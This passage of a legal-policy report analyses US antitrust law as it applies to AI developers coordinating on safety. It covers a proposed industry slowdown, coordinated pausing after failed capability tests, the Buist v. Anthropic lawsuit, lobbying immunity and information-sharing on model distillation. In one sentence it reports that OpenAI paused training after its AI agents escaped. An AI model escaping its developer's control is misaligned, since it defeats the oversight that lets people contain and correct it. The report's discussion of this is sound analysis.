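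The dentists who withheld X-rays from insurers tried a similar defense in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). They argued that insurers who judged a case from X-rays alone would refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court declined to apply the per se rule, which it is reluctant to apply to the rules of professional associations. It still ruled against the dentists, without requiring a detailed study of the market, because they had jointly withheld something their customers wanted. The Court treated the claim about patients' health as the same argument the engineers had made, that people left free to choose would choose badly.

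Felstead notes that courts can use this shortened inquiry, called a "quick look", where anyone with a rudimentary understanding of economics would see that an agreement harms customers. So developers could persuade a judge not to apply the per se rule to their slowdown and still lose quickly.

The dentists also argued that the insurers were breaking Indiana law because the insurers' staff were in effect practicing dentistry without a license. The Court answered that even if this was true, it did not entitle competitors to collude to stop it. Similarly, developers who thought a rival was breaking a safety law would have to go to a regulator or a court rather than enforce the law by agreement among themselves.

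### Defenses that might work

The most favorable precedent is *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court decision on student aid. For decades, the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to award aid only according to financial need. They met every year to compare what they would charge each student admitted to more than one of the schools. The Justice Department considered this price fixing. The Ivy League universities settled, but MIT went to trial and lost under a "quick look", an abbreviated form of antitrust analysis.

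The appeals court sent the case back for a full inquiry under the rule of reason and told the trial judge to consider two of MIT's claims: that the agreement let able students attend who could not otherwise afford to, and that a more varied student body improved the education the universities sold. A court that followed this reasoning might hear evidence that a pause made AI models better or useful to more people.

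*Brown University* would probably not help developers much. The appeals court gave weight to the universities' status as charities and to the lack of evidence that they wanted more revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which may pursue social aims as well as profit, but they compete with each other and with Google to sell subscriptions. The decision also does not bind federal courts in California, where the developers are most likely to be sued. In *Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court wrote that it had regularly refused to excuse restraints on the ground that they served important social aims other than competition, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. MIT never won a final ruling because the case settled. Congress later gave universities a temporary exemption for some agreements on aid, which expired in 2022.

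Developers could also present a delay as ancillary to joint testing, meaning reasonably necessary to a lawful project. Suppose company B's researchers need three weeks to test company A's unreleased model, and A promises not to release it during that time, because the test would otherwise be pointless. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to that promise, and A would probably win. The argument is weaker if B also agrees to hold back its own model, since testing A's model does not require that delay, or if A must wait until B is satisfied, however long that takes. The ancillary restraints doctrine may therefore protect a pause of some weeks tied to a particular test, but it offers little to companies that want the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

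The developers' remaining defense is that a safer model is a better product, because they used the delay to repair faults and buyers got something more reliable. They would have difficulty explaining why this required an agreement. If customers value safety enough, a company should win business by delaying its own model to repair it. Otherwise, the benefit goes to other people, and a court would find it hard to count that benefit under *Professional Engineers*.

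Developers can reply that customers value safety but cannot judge it. The Supreme Court gave weight to a similar point in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), a case about a professional association's limits on advertising. The Court reasoned that because patients find it hard to compare dentists, restrictions on misleading advertisements might help competition rather than harm it. This is a reasonable argument for shared tests and honest reporting of the results, but a weaker one for delay, because developers could inform buyers by publishing the test results and let them decide.

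One of the unnamed experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 objected to any weighing of safety against lost competition. The expert wrote that *Professional Engineers* arguably rules it out and that the agencies have neither the remit nor the expertise to do it. The expert also feared that accepting safety as a justification would let in many other social aims. The expert reads the case broadly. A court can count a safer product as higher quality without deciding whether competition is good for humanity. But developers would have to limit their argument to product quality, and the main reason for a general slowdown is the effect of the race on everyone else.

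### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, is the most detailed proposal for a slowdown, and it avoids some of these problems by being narrow. As Felstead describes it, the scheme begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research. Other developers are notified and do the same with their own similar models. The developers then investigate the capability, add safeguards, and resume work only when they meet defined safety thresholds.

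The pause starts when somebody finds a danger and ends when the developers have dealt with it. Both features make the scheme easier to defend than a general slowdown. However, a developer must stop work when a competitor's model fails a test, even if its own model has failed none. Jointly withholding research is a further restriction that the companies would have to justify separately. They could probably justify withholding a paper that explains how to reproduce the danger, but it would be harder to justify withholding everything "related" to it.

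Alaga and Schuett set out four versions of pausing, and the legal risk depends on which one developers adopt. Under voluntary pausing, companies make no promises to each other. Each decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure, so there is no agreement for section 1 to cover. Companies may even watch each other and act alike. In an industry with few sellers, each one considers what the others are likely to do, and courts have repeatedly held that this alone is not a conspiracy.

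Felstead thinks unilateral pauses would achieve little, which may be too pessimistic about releases. Everyone can see whether a company has launched a model, and a company that holds back can resume as soon as a rival launches. However, a company cannot easily tell whether a competitor has stopped a training run, and the competitor gains most by continuing in secret. Voluntary pausing is therefore least reliable for the activity that most worries Anthropic's research institute, the use of AI to build more capable successors.

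In another version, each developer makes a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who runs the tests and decides when to call a pause. Felstead considers this more defensible than a contract among the developers themselves, but he points out that one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. A federal appeals court dealt with a comparable arrangement in *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), where a retailer had persuaded leading toy makers, one at a time, to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. The toy makers did not want to give up that business unless their competitors did too, and the retailer passed assurances between them. The court upheld the finding that the toy makers had agreed with one another as well as with the retailer.

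An auditor who told each developer that the others had signed would be in a similar position to Toys "R" Us. The developers would face less antitrust risk if each contract were independent of the others and the auditor applied published criteria to one company at a time. But then if one company failed, no other would have to stop, so the pauses would no longer be coordinated.

The version with the most antitrust risk is a pausing agreement, in which developers promise each other to commission tests, report failures and stop work until they meet the thresholds. Felstead warns that a court might treat this as a naked output restriction (one that serves no wider joint project) and apply the per se rule. In the remaining version, the law itself requires the pause, and this largely removes the antitrust problem.

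In his June 2026 article, Felstead mainly argues that the features that would make a pause work would also prove an agreement. Anthropic's research institute had written that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and that developers must be able to verify that the others have stopped. Each of these features would help the plaintiff in court.

| Feature | Why a pause needs it | What a plaintiff could prove with it |
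|---|---|---|
| Commitment to stop | No developer wants to stop alone | That the companies agreed |
| Notice of failed tests | Others must know when to stop | That rivals discussed future output |
| Inspection | Secret training is hard to detect | That each relied on the others' restraint |
| Penalty for breaking the pause | Leaving must cost more than it gains | That the commitment was binding |
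| Defined start and end | Everyone must stop and resume together | The terms of the agreement |

Price-fixing cartels also need inspections and penalties. Their members are always tempted to undercut the agreed price, so they look for ways to detect and punish cheating. Developers who had agreed to pause would face the same temptation to cheat, because each could gain by overtaking a rival that kept its word. They could weaken the evidence against them by dropping the inspections and the penalty, but they would then have to trust each other.

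Keeping the pact secret or informal would not protect the companies. An unwritten agreement is just as illegal as a written one, and secrecy would make a claim of good faith much harder to believe. Careful drafting can improve the chance that a court will apply the rule of reason, but it cannot remove the conflict between making a pause reliable and keeping it lawful.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

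Four paying AI subscribers have already sued over an alleged slowdown. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in Northern California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok. Huamani reported that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers to all four companies' services nationwide. They seek treble damages and an injunction to stop the conduct.

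*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the agreement the plaintiffs allege. On the morning of 12 September, Amodei called for "industry-wide coordination" and for limits on the rate of progress. Within about an hour, Musk shared the proposal with the words "Dario is right". Altman then wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed that summer. Two days later, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

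The plaintiffs also allege that representatives of the companies had been meeting regularly in a working group since July. They cite a July statement, signed by executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and OpenAI's confirmation on 15 September that the three companies had been working together for several weeks.

According to Stan, the plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' fears about safety are fake. They do not need to, because good motives are not a defense under the per se rule and *Professional Engineers* limits the use of safety as a defense. Huamani reported that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company that slows down on its own.

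They allege an unusual injury, since subscription prices have not risen. Levine explains that they claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Subscribers pay for access to the best current model and for a stream of improvements, so if the companies agree to improve more slowly, subscribers pay the same price for a less valuable service. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service costs $20 a month but is worth only $18 at competitive prices because of its slower improvement. The overcharge of $2 a month, for ten million subscribers over a year, comes to $240 million, or $720 million after trebling.

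Antitrust law recognizes this kind of harm, since lower quality at the same price is much like a higher price. But it would be hard to prove, because an expert witness would have to estimate which models the companies would have released, when, and how much subscribers would have valued them. The plaintiffs also concede that no effect on products had yet appeared when they sued. This seriously weakens the claim for damages, which requires an injury that has already happened. It matters less for the injunction, because federal law allows injunctions against threatened loss.

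Levine reported on 3 October that the plaintiffs had served all four companies and none had yet responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October. The court had not certified a class, which it must do before the four plaintiffs can represent other subscribers. It had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

### Public statements as evidence of an agreement

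Defendants in such a case usually ask the judge to dismiss it before they have to hand over internal documents. The standard for dismissal comes from *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers had accused the large regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories, relying mainly on the fact that none had entered another's. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, holding that a plaintiff must allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible. Similar behavior is not enough if each company had its own reasons for it. The Court was concerned that the cost of producing documents might otherwise push defendants to settle weak cases.

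The *Buist* plaintiffs can point to plenty of communication but hardly any conduct, the reverse of the problem the plaintiffs had in *Twombly*. They can say who wrote what and when, which many antitrust plaintiffs cannot, but they must still plausibly allege that the executives exchanged commitments rather than opinions.

The plaintiffs' best precedent may be *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and demanded that they restrict showings at cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that they had conspired, even without proof that they had communicated directly, because each knew of the plan for joint action and took part in it. In the plaintiffs' account, Amodei's essay served the same function as the letter. But the distributors changed their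 behavior, and no AI company has so far been reported to have delayed a model because of the essay. OpenAI did pause its training in July, but its agents had just escaped, which gave it an obvious separate reason to pause.

Altman committed OpenAI to giving outside evaluators access. That step limits nobody's output, and Anthropic had promised it unconditionally. Musk's three words could easily mean that he found the essay persuasive. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because the plaintiffs do not connect the company with the July statement or with the work that OpenAI confirmed in September. Altman's later comment that progress should be slower is the most damaging statement, but a person can hold that view, or want a law that slows progress, without having promised a competitor anything.

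The plaintiffs in *Twombly* also relied on a public remark, a telephone executive's comment to a newspaper that entering a rival's territory might bring in a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could read the whole article, in which the executive had also said that the business made no economic sense. A judge in *Buist* could likewise read the whole essay and the replies. Amodei asked for a waiver before certain conversations took place, which suggests that at least some of them had not yet happened. Stan says the plaintiffs use Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as evidence of intent, but the refusal is less striking when read in full. Huamani quotes Altman as saying, just after he had welcomed federal safety requirements, that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", and he did not mention slowing down in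 that sentence.

Making an agreement public does not make it lawful, however. In 2016 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit accusing the four largest US airlines of agreeing to limit the seats they offered. The plaintiffs relied partly on executives' public praise of "capacity discipline". But the airlines had also restrained their capacity, and the plaintiffs could point to the effect on fares. Public remarks to investors also helped a suit over baggage fees at Delta and AirTran survive a motion to dismiss, but the airlines won years later because the plaintiffs had too little evidence of an agreement.

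An executive's offer to collude can also lead to legal action, even if no competitor accepts it. The FTC treats such an offer as an unfair method of competition under the FTC Act, which private plaintiffs cannot sue under. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only rival how the two might end a price war. A company that says it will slow AI development if its competitors do comes close to making such an offer, though the FTC would have a harder case if the company publicly asked the government to approve the plan first.

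Companies are allowed to meet to discuss safety, and the federal appeals court that covers California has held that attending meetings where competitors exchange information and advocate strategies does not by itself suggest an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if they could credibly allege that the working group discussed release dates or limits on training at the private meetings. On the facts reported so far, a judge applying *Twombly* would probably dismiss the claim, perhaps with permission to amend it.

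### Asking the government for permission

The companies have a separate defense for everything they said to the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued railroads that had campaigned for laws against trucking. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit competitors from jointly asking for legislation, even if their aim is to harm a rival. The Court extended this protection to lobbying of executive officials in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). Under the resulting Noerr-Pennington doctrine, developers can jointly ask Congress for an exemption, ask the Justice Department for a waiver, or propose a law that would slow all of them down.

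The July statement called on the government to support a worldwide slowing of automated AI development, so it is largely protected. The plaintiffs seem to have anticipated this. Huamani reported that they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

Companies lose the protection when they put the restriction into effect themselves. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They were seeking a change in the law, and they said better pay would improve their clients' defense. The Supreme Court still held that they had broken antitrust law, because the refusal itself restricted supply before the city did anything. AI developers that jointly stopped training until Congress passed a safety law would be in much the same position.

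Working through a private standards body would not exempt AI developers from antitrust law. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private association to keep plastic conduit out of its model safety code. State and local governments routinely adopted the code as law, but the Supreme Court still refused to treat the association as a government. Developers who set limits on progress through a body like the one Hassabis proposed would have to defend those limits under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

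Noerr-Pennington prevents plaintiffs from basing liability on a request to the government, but the Court said in *Pennington* that a judge may admit evidence of lobbying if it helps to explain the purpose of other conduct. Stan reports that the plaintiffs cite Amodei's mention of a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. If a judge allows this, a company's request for permission could become evidence against it. The request would be weak evidence on its own, since a company that means to obey the law also has reason to ask, and the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down.

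## Evidence that antitrust fears deter cooperation

Fear of antitrust liability has probably made cooperation among AI developers slower and narrower, but there is little public evidence that it has prevented much cooperation. The best evidence concerns distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another. In June 2026 the head of the developers' main industry body told Congress that antitrust law was the reason its members had not discussed how to counter distillation by foreign companies. Much of the other evidence comes from people who want the law changed.

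Advocates of an exemption need to show that fear of antitrust law has deterred cooperation that would have been lawful and useful. Evidence that companies worry about the law is not enough, because the law is meant to deter companies from forming cartels.

### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence would be a named project that a company dropped on legal advice. For example, if two developers cancelled a plan to test each other's unreleased models after their lawyers objected, outsiders could examine whether the plan was lawful and whether the companies had other reasons to cancel. Such cases rarely become public because communications between a company and its lawyers are confidential, and a company that discloses some of its legal advice may have to hand over more of it in a later lawsuit.

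Researchers could also study how companies respond to changes in the law or in official guidance. If fear of liability deters cooperation, companies should cooperate more when the legal risk falls and less when it rises. Another test would be to compare otherwise similar companies and see whether those with more to lose from a lawsuit cooperate less.

The International Center for Law & Economics wants the enforcement agencies to restore and widen their old safe harbors for collaboration, which were only agency guidance. In comments to the agencies in 2026, it argued that the main harm from legal uncertainty is the collaborations that never occur because companies narrow, delay or abandon them. This is a fair point, and it means that a shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence against a chilling effect. But the shortage isn't evidence for one either, because outsiders would see the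 same thing whether lawyers blocked many projects or nobody proposed any.

ICLE gave two examples from AI, both taken from other sources. One was Felstead's suggestion, offered only as a possibility, that antitrust concerns had confined the joint tests of 2025 to released models. The other was a news report about distillation. Writers on this subject often cite each other, so there are fewer independent observations than articles.

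### Distillation and the Frontier Model Forum

Distillation has many ordinary uses, such as making a smaller and cheaper version of a company's own model. Developers call it adversarial when an outsider does it on an industrial scale and in breach of their terms of service. Adversarial distillation is a safety problem because the copy gains much of the original's ability without its safeguards. It is also a commercial problem because the copier gets cheaply what the developer spent heavily to build.

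Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, appeared before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he declined to advocate specific policies because the Forum has a rule against lobbying. He nevertheless called for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, though he did not ask for an exemption. He added that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

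Meserole made his strongest statement later in the hearing, after a congressman asked how the United States could avoid depending on Chinese models. He answered that the information needed to counter distillation was spread among many companies, according to the transcript (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law to even have a conversation" about identifying distillation, and had not discussed countering it because of "existing antitrust concerns".

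This testimony comes close to describing a named project that companies dropped on legal advice. Meserole identified the subject and the reason, and he was under oath and in a position to know. But he did not describe a particular proposal that lawyers had rejected. He also spoke only for the Forum, so its members may have discussed the matter elsewhere. The Forum depends on the support of six companies that would all benefit from being free to act jointly against copying.

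That commercial interest makes his account more credible in one respect. Companies often have business reasons to keep safety work from their rivals, and outsiders can't easily tell these reasons from legal caution. With distillation, however, the leading developers have a business reason to cooperate, because the copiers threaten them all. If the companies still avoided the subject, something else must have held them back, and antitrust law is a plausible explanation.

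The companies had not avoided it altogether. Two months before the hearing, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. According to ICLE's summary of that report, they were unsure what they could lawfully share and indicated that clearer rules would help them do more. This is consistent with Meserole's answer if the companies were cautiously exchanging signs of distillation but had not started to plan a joint response. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (August 2026) goes further and asserts that US companies are not collaborating to stop distillation, which is true only if detecting it does not count as part of stopping it.

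Whether the Forum's caution was a chilling effect depends on what its members would otherwise have discussed. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has identified information that would be useful to share, including account details, network origins, patterns of behavior and digital fingerprints of prompts. Sharing this information looks lawful. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange details of their contracts with builders, some of whom used those contracts to get more cement at a fixed price than they were entitled to. AI developers could similarly argue that they are protecting themselves against customers who deceive them. A lawyer who forbade them even to compare suspicious accounts would probably be too cautious.

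Other responses carry more risk. If all the leading developers agree to cut off a suspected copier, an innocent customer could lose access to every leading model and would have good reason to sue. Just Security also describes a coordinated limited release, in which developers at first offer a new model only to trusted partners. They would have to act together, because a copier needs access to only one of several comparable models. The article concedes that such a plan could resemble an output restriction and might therefore be illegal per se. A lawyer would be right to advise the Forum against it. Meserole did not say which responses the members had in mind. A conversation about suspicious accounts could easily turn into one about limiting releases, which may be why the members avoided it.

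It is also uncertain how much harm this caution does. Meserole told the subcommittee that foreign models used to trail American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trail by about four to six, and that he thought distillation was partly responsible. But each developer can already block suspicious accounts on its own, and nobody has shown how much of the lost lead a joint response would have preserved. An antitrust exemption also would not resolve the doubts about export controls that he mentioned in his written statement.

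In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, according to Just Security. Two months later, the Forum's members had still not discussed a joint response. The promise was not formal guidance and could not have protected them from private lawsuits.

### Requests for guidance and reports of lawyers' advice

AI companies have asked for legal clarity for years. Anthropic asked the government for guidance in 2024 and has written that clarity about antitrust "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards" (quoted in Felstead). Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar calls for government action. These requests are reasonable evidence that the companies think about antitrust when they consider working together, but much weaker evidence that they have given up any cooperation because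 of it. Requests are easy to make, and any company would like to face less legal risk.

The Justice Department and the FTC received more such requests in 2026, when they invited comments on new guidelines for collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) wrote that the withdrawal of the old guidelines had increased uncertainty for projects such as AI performance benchmarking, especially for startups. As an investor in startups, the firm has an interest in lighter rules for them. Benchmarking is also a doubtful example of deterrence, since rival chip and computing companies continued to publish joint benchmark results in 2025 through MLCommons, an industry consortium.

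Employees' accounts of what their lawyers have told them are more direct evidence of how companies decide. Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers, in off-the-record meetings, frequently cite their in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason there is not more collaboration. People may be franker in such meetings than in public, but the article names no company or project, so nobody else can check the account. Its writers also have a stake in the matter, having developed a legislative proposal in 2025 through the Law Reform Institute, which later gave input on the Schiff-Banks bill and supports it. Even if the account is accurate, antitrust may not be the real reason, because a manager who dislikes a project may find it easier to blame the lawyers than to explain the actual objection.

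Just Security also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. The institute argued that, without guidance or a safe harbor, "risk-averse" legal teams at the leading developers were unlikely to allow "any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". In its broadest form, this prediction has not held up. No guidance on AI safety followed, yet within two years the Forum's members were sharing information about threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models.

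A narrower version of the prediction may still be right. The Forum's arrangement is a formal channel that six large companies agreed on in advance. The institute was writing about ordinary employees, and Just Security describes how the law might discourage them in particular. A researcher might find a problem that probably affects a rival's model too, and want to contact someone there. The company's lawyers can't give general permission for this because the answer depends heavily on the facts, so they have to review each case. A busy researcher may decide not to ask because the review takes time. A useful conversation is then lost, although no lawyer refused it and the company has no record of a dropped project.

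Some experts and officials with less reason to exaggerate have accepted that antitrust law can deter useful cooperation. One of the unnamed experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted rejected an exemption and thought that a standard-setting organization might deal with safety within the existing rules, but conceded that the lack of an exemption "risks chilling procompetitive conduct due to fear of legal risk". In their 2000 guidelines, which Felstead quotes, the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that a perception of official skepticism may deter useful agreements. In 2014 they found such hesitation among companies that might have shared information about cyber threats. These are credible statements about antitrust law in general, but they do not establish how large the effect is among AI developers, which differ from most companies in having very large legal budgets and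 unusually strong reasons to cooperate.

### What developers have done without an exemption

According to Meserole, all six members of the Forum have joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in the most advanced models. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Forum has also allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security. Its members evidently found a way to do this under current law. It is harder to tell how much they share, because the Forum has published very few details of how the agreement works, as Felstead noted in 2025. Meserole also has an interest in presenting his organization's work as successful and in asking for clearer rules.

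The agencies' withdrawal of their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 allows a rough test of whether guidance matters. Melissa Holyoak, an FTC commissioner who dissented, warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark" (quoted by ICLE). If the guidelines had been easing developers' antitrust fears, cooperation should have declined after the withdrawal. Instead, the Forum announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic carried out their joint tests later that year, and the exchanges about distillation were under way by April 2026.

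The test is rough because the old safe harbors had hardly covered the largest developers, so those companies lost little. The Forum's members had presumably been negotiating their agreement for some time, and increasingly capable models gave companies more reason to cooperate regardless of the law. They might have cooperated even more with the guidelines in place. The sequence is evidence against a chilling effect so strong that lawyers refuse all significant cooperation until the government reassures them, but a weaker effect could easily have been present.

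Altman's statement that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption supports the same conclusion, although in the reply Huamani quotes he did not claim that every kind of agreement was already legal. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, was less guarded and saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the three companies to coordinate on safety. His disclosure that they were already working together is stronger evidence than any opinion about the law, because the third premise is about conduct.

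OpenAI had reasons to sound confident. A company already in talks with its rivals can hardly say that the talks need antitrust immunity, since a plaintiff could quote the remark in court. OpenAI also benefits from appearing to act responsibly without waiting for Congress. Neither Altman nor Lehane described the agenda in any detail in their reported remarks, so the lawyers may have kept the more sensitive subjects off it.

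Anthropic took part in the same work while its chief executive was asking for a waiver. It may have wanted extra protection for the talks, or it may have considered them safe and wanted the waiver for something riskier. The second reading fits better with Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which reported in October that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. If that reading is right, OpenAI's confidence and Anthropic's caution are compatible, because they were about different kinds of cooperation.

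The federal agencies do not appear to have brought a case against any genuine AI safety agreement, and *Buist v. Anthropic* is a private suit. Felstead and Just Security both argue that legal uncertainty deters such agreements and would have had good reason to mention an agency case, but neither cites one. The lack of federal cases is somewhat reassuring. But developers have made few safety agreements so far, and chose kinds that carry less antitrust risk, so it is hard to infer how the agencies would treat a riskier one.

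### Secrecy, rivalry and convenience

Just Security calls antitrust fear "a central factor" but acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. These causes are hard to separate. The table compares the legal risk of several activities with a company's commercial reasons to avoid them. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Activity | Antitrust risk | Commercial reason to refuse | What developers have done |
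|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats and flaws | Low | Weak | Forum members agreed to do it in 2025 |
| Testing a rival's released models | Low | Weak | OpenAI and Anthropic did it in 2025 |
| Testing a rival's unreleased models | Moderate | Strong | No reported case |
| Exchanging signs of distillation | Fairly low | Weak | Began by April 2026, with caution |
| Planning a joint response to distillation | Depends on the response | Weak | Not discussed in the Forum by June 2026 |
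| Coordinated slowdown | High | Strong, unless rivals reliably join | Alleged in a lawsuit, not proved |

In most rows, legal risk and commercial reluctance rise together. Developers have done what was both legally safe and commercially easy, and they would have behaved in much the same way if they had never considered antitrust law. A joint response to distillation is the exception, since the companies had a commercial reason to plan one and did not, so Meserole's answer deserves more weight than a general complaint about uncertainty. But this is only one case, and distillation differs from most safety problems because the companies are trying to protect their products from competitors. Fear of antitrust law could deter cooperation on distillation while commercial secrecy remained the main obstacle to cooperation on other problems, such as testing unreleased models.

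Personal rivalry probably explains some of the gaps in cooperation. SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum, although it faces the same antitrust law as the six companies that are, including its main rivals. Antitrust fear therefore can't be the whole reason it stays out. Musk helped to found OpenAI, later sued it, and now competes with it. Yet he publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, so rivalry does not rule out agreement on safety.

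The Forum also has no startups among its members. Just Security suggests that legal review is a greater burden for small companies, which have fewer lawyers, and a16z makes a similar argument. However, a small company is less likely to lose an antitrust case because it has little market power. Small developers should therefore be more willing than Google to cooperate if the main deterrent is fear of losing in court, and less willing if it is the cost of legal advice. The absence of startups from the Forum is consistent with the cost of advice being the main deterrent, but a simpler explanation is that the Forum exists for companies that build the most capable models. Comparing researchers' informal contacts at small companies with those at large ones would be more useful, but nobody seems to have done this.

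The least charitable explanation is that antitrust law is an excuse. A company that does not want to cooperate can blame the law, and one that wants to compete less can present an exemption as a safety measure. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September 2026 FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. The two requests are compatible. A developer that believes AI is advancing dangerously fast may want a law that slows everyone down, and permission to slow down by agreement if Congress does not pass one. But a developer that only wanted to weaken competition could also make both requests.

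Some of the requests give reason to doubt the charge. In 2024 Anthropic asked for guidance under existing law, which would not have protected it from private lawsuits or allowed it to restrict output. Meserole also asked only for guidance. A company that wanted a shield from competition would gain little from either request. The request for a broad exemption to allow a slowdown is easier to suspect, because the exemption would let companies restrict output together, as a cartel does.

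A company could show that its antitrust fears were sincere by asking the government whether it would object to a specific plan, since approval would leave the company without an excuse. If the agencies issued guidance that clearly permitted a joint response to distillation, and the Forum's members began to plan one soon afterwards, that would be good evidence that antitrust fear had held them back. If they still did nothing, it would seem more likely that antitrust had been an excuse.

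### Why a lawyer may refuse a strong case

A lawyer can think that a project is legal and still reasonably advise against it. Consider a hypothetical developer with 30 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, which comes to $7.2 billion. It could agree with a rival to hold back a risky feature while their researchers test it together. The developer's lawyer thinks the agreement is lawful, but sees a 5% chance that a court would disagree and find that subscribers had lost 2% of the value of their service over a year. The calculation is as follows:

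- Loss to subscribers: 2% of $7.2 billion = $144 million
- Treble damages: 3 × $144 million = $432 million
- Expected loss to the developer: 5% of $432 million = $21.6 million

The developer would also have to pay its own lawyers, even if it won. Whatever its interests, a16z is right that an investigation or lawsuit can be extremely costly even when the conduct is lawful. The example may also understate the developer's exposure. Under federal antitrust law, a plaintiff can collect all the damages from any one company in an illegal agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a company that pays cannot make the others contribute. If the rival had as many subscribers with the same loss, the developer could have to pay for them too.

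Now suppose that the joint tests would prevent accidents that would otherwise cost society $200 million on average, and that the developer would bear only 5% of that cost, or $10 million. The agreement would be well worth making for society, but the developer would be accepting an expected loss of $21.6 million from the legal risk to gain $10 million, so its lawyer would advise against it. Most of the benefit would go to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

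The result depends heavily on the lawyer's estimate of the risk. If clearer law reduced the chance of losing from 5% to 1%, the expected loss would fall to $4.32 million and the same developer would go ahead, as long as legal fees did not use up the difference. Sharing a report about a security flaw would usually cause subscribers no loss, so there would be no damages to treble and the developer would fear only the cost of a weak lawsuit. The example therefore better explains why a developer would hesitate to delay a feature than why it would hesitate to share a warning.

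The expected loss is also only 0.3% of the developer's subscription revenue, although a defeat in court would cost it 6%. Executives who believed their own warnings about catastrophic danger could accept the risk and overrule the lawyer, at least if there was no serious prospect of criminal charges. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic presumably made a similar decision before they began working together in 2026. A researcher who wants to ask a counterpart at another company about a strange test result cannot make that decision, and may not think the question important enough to take to someone who can. If antitrust fear is suppressing useful cooperation, it is probably preventing many small exchanges like this one, which executives never hear about.

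## Business review letters, advisory opinions and agency guidance

The Justice Department and the FTC could remove much of the antitrust doubt about reporting flaws and testing models without help from Congress. They can answer questions about a particular plan or publish guidance on a category of conduct, and they have previously cleared cyberattack information-sharing plans that closely resemble what AI developers want to do. But no AI developer is publicly known to have asked for such an answer, and the agencies have had no general guidance on collaboration since 2024. Neither an answer nor guidance would stop subscribers or states from suing.

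### How a business review letter works

In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge conduct that a company proposes. The Department has no authority to give private parties legal advice, so it describes only its enforcement intentions and leaves the courts to decide whether the conduct is legal. The rules are in the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* (28 C.F.R. § 50.6).

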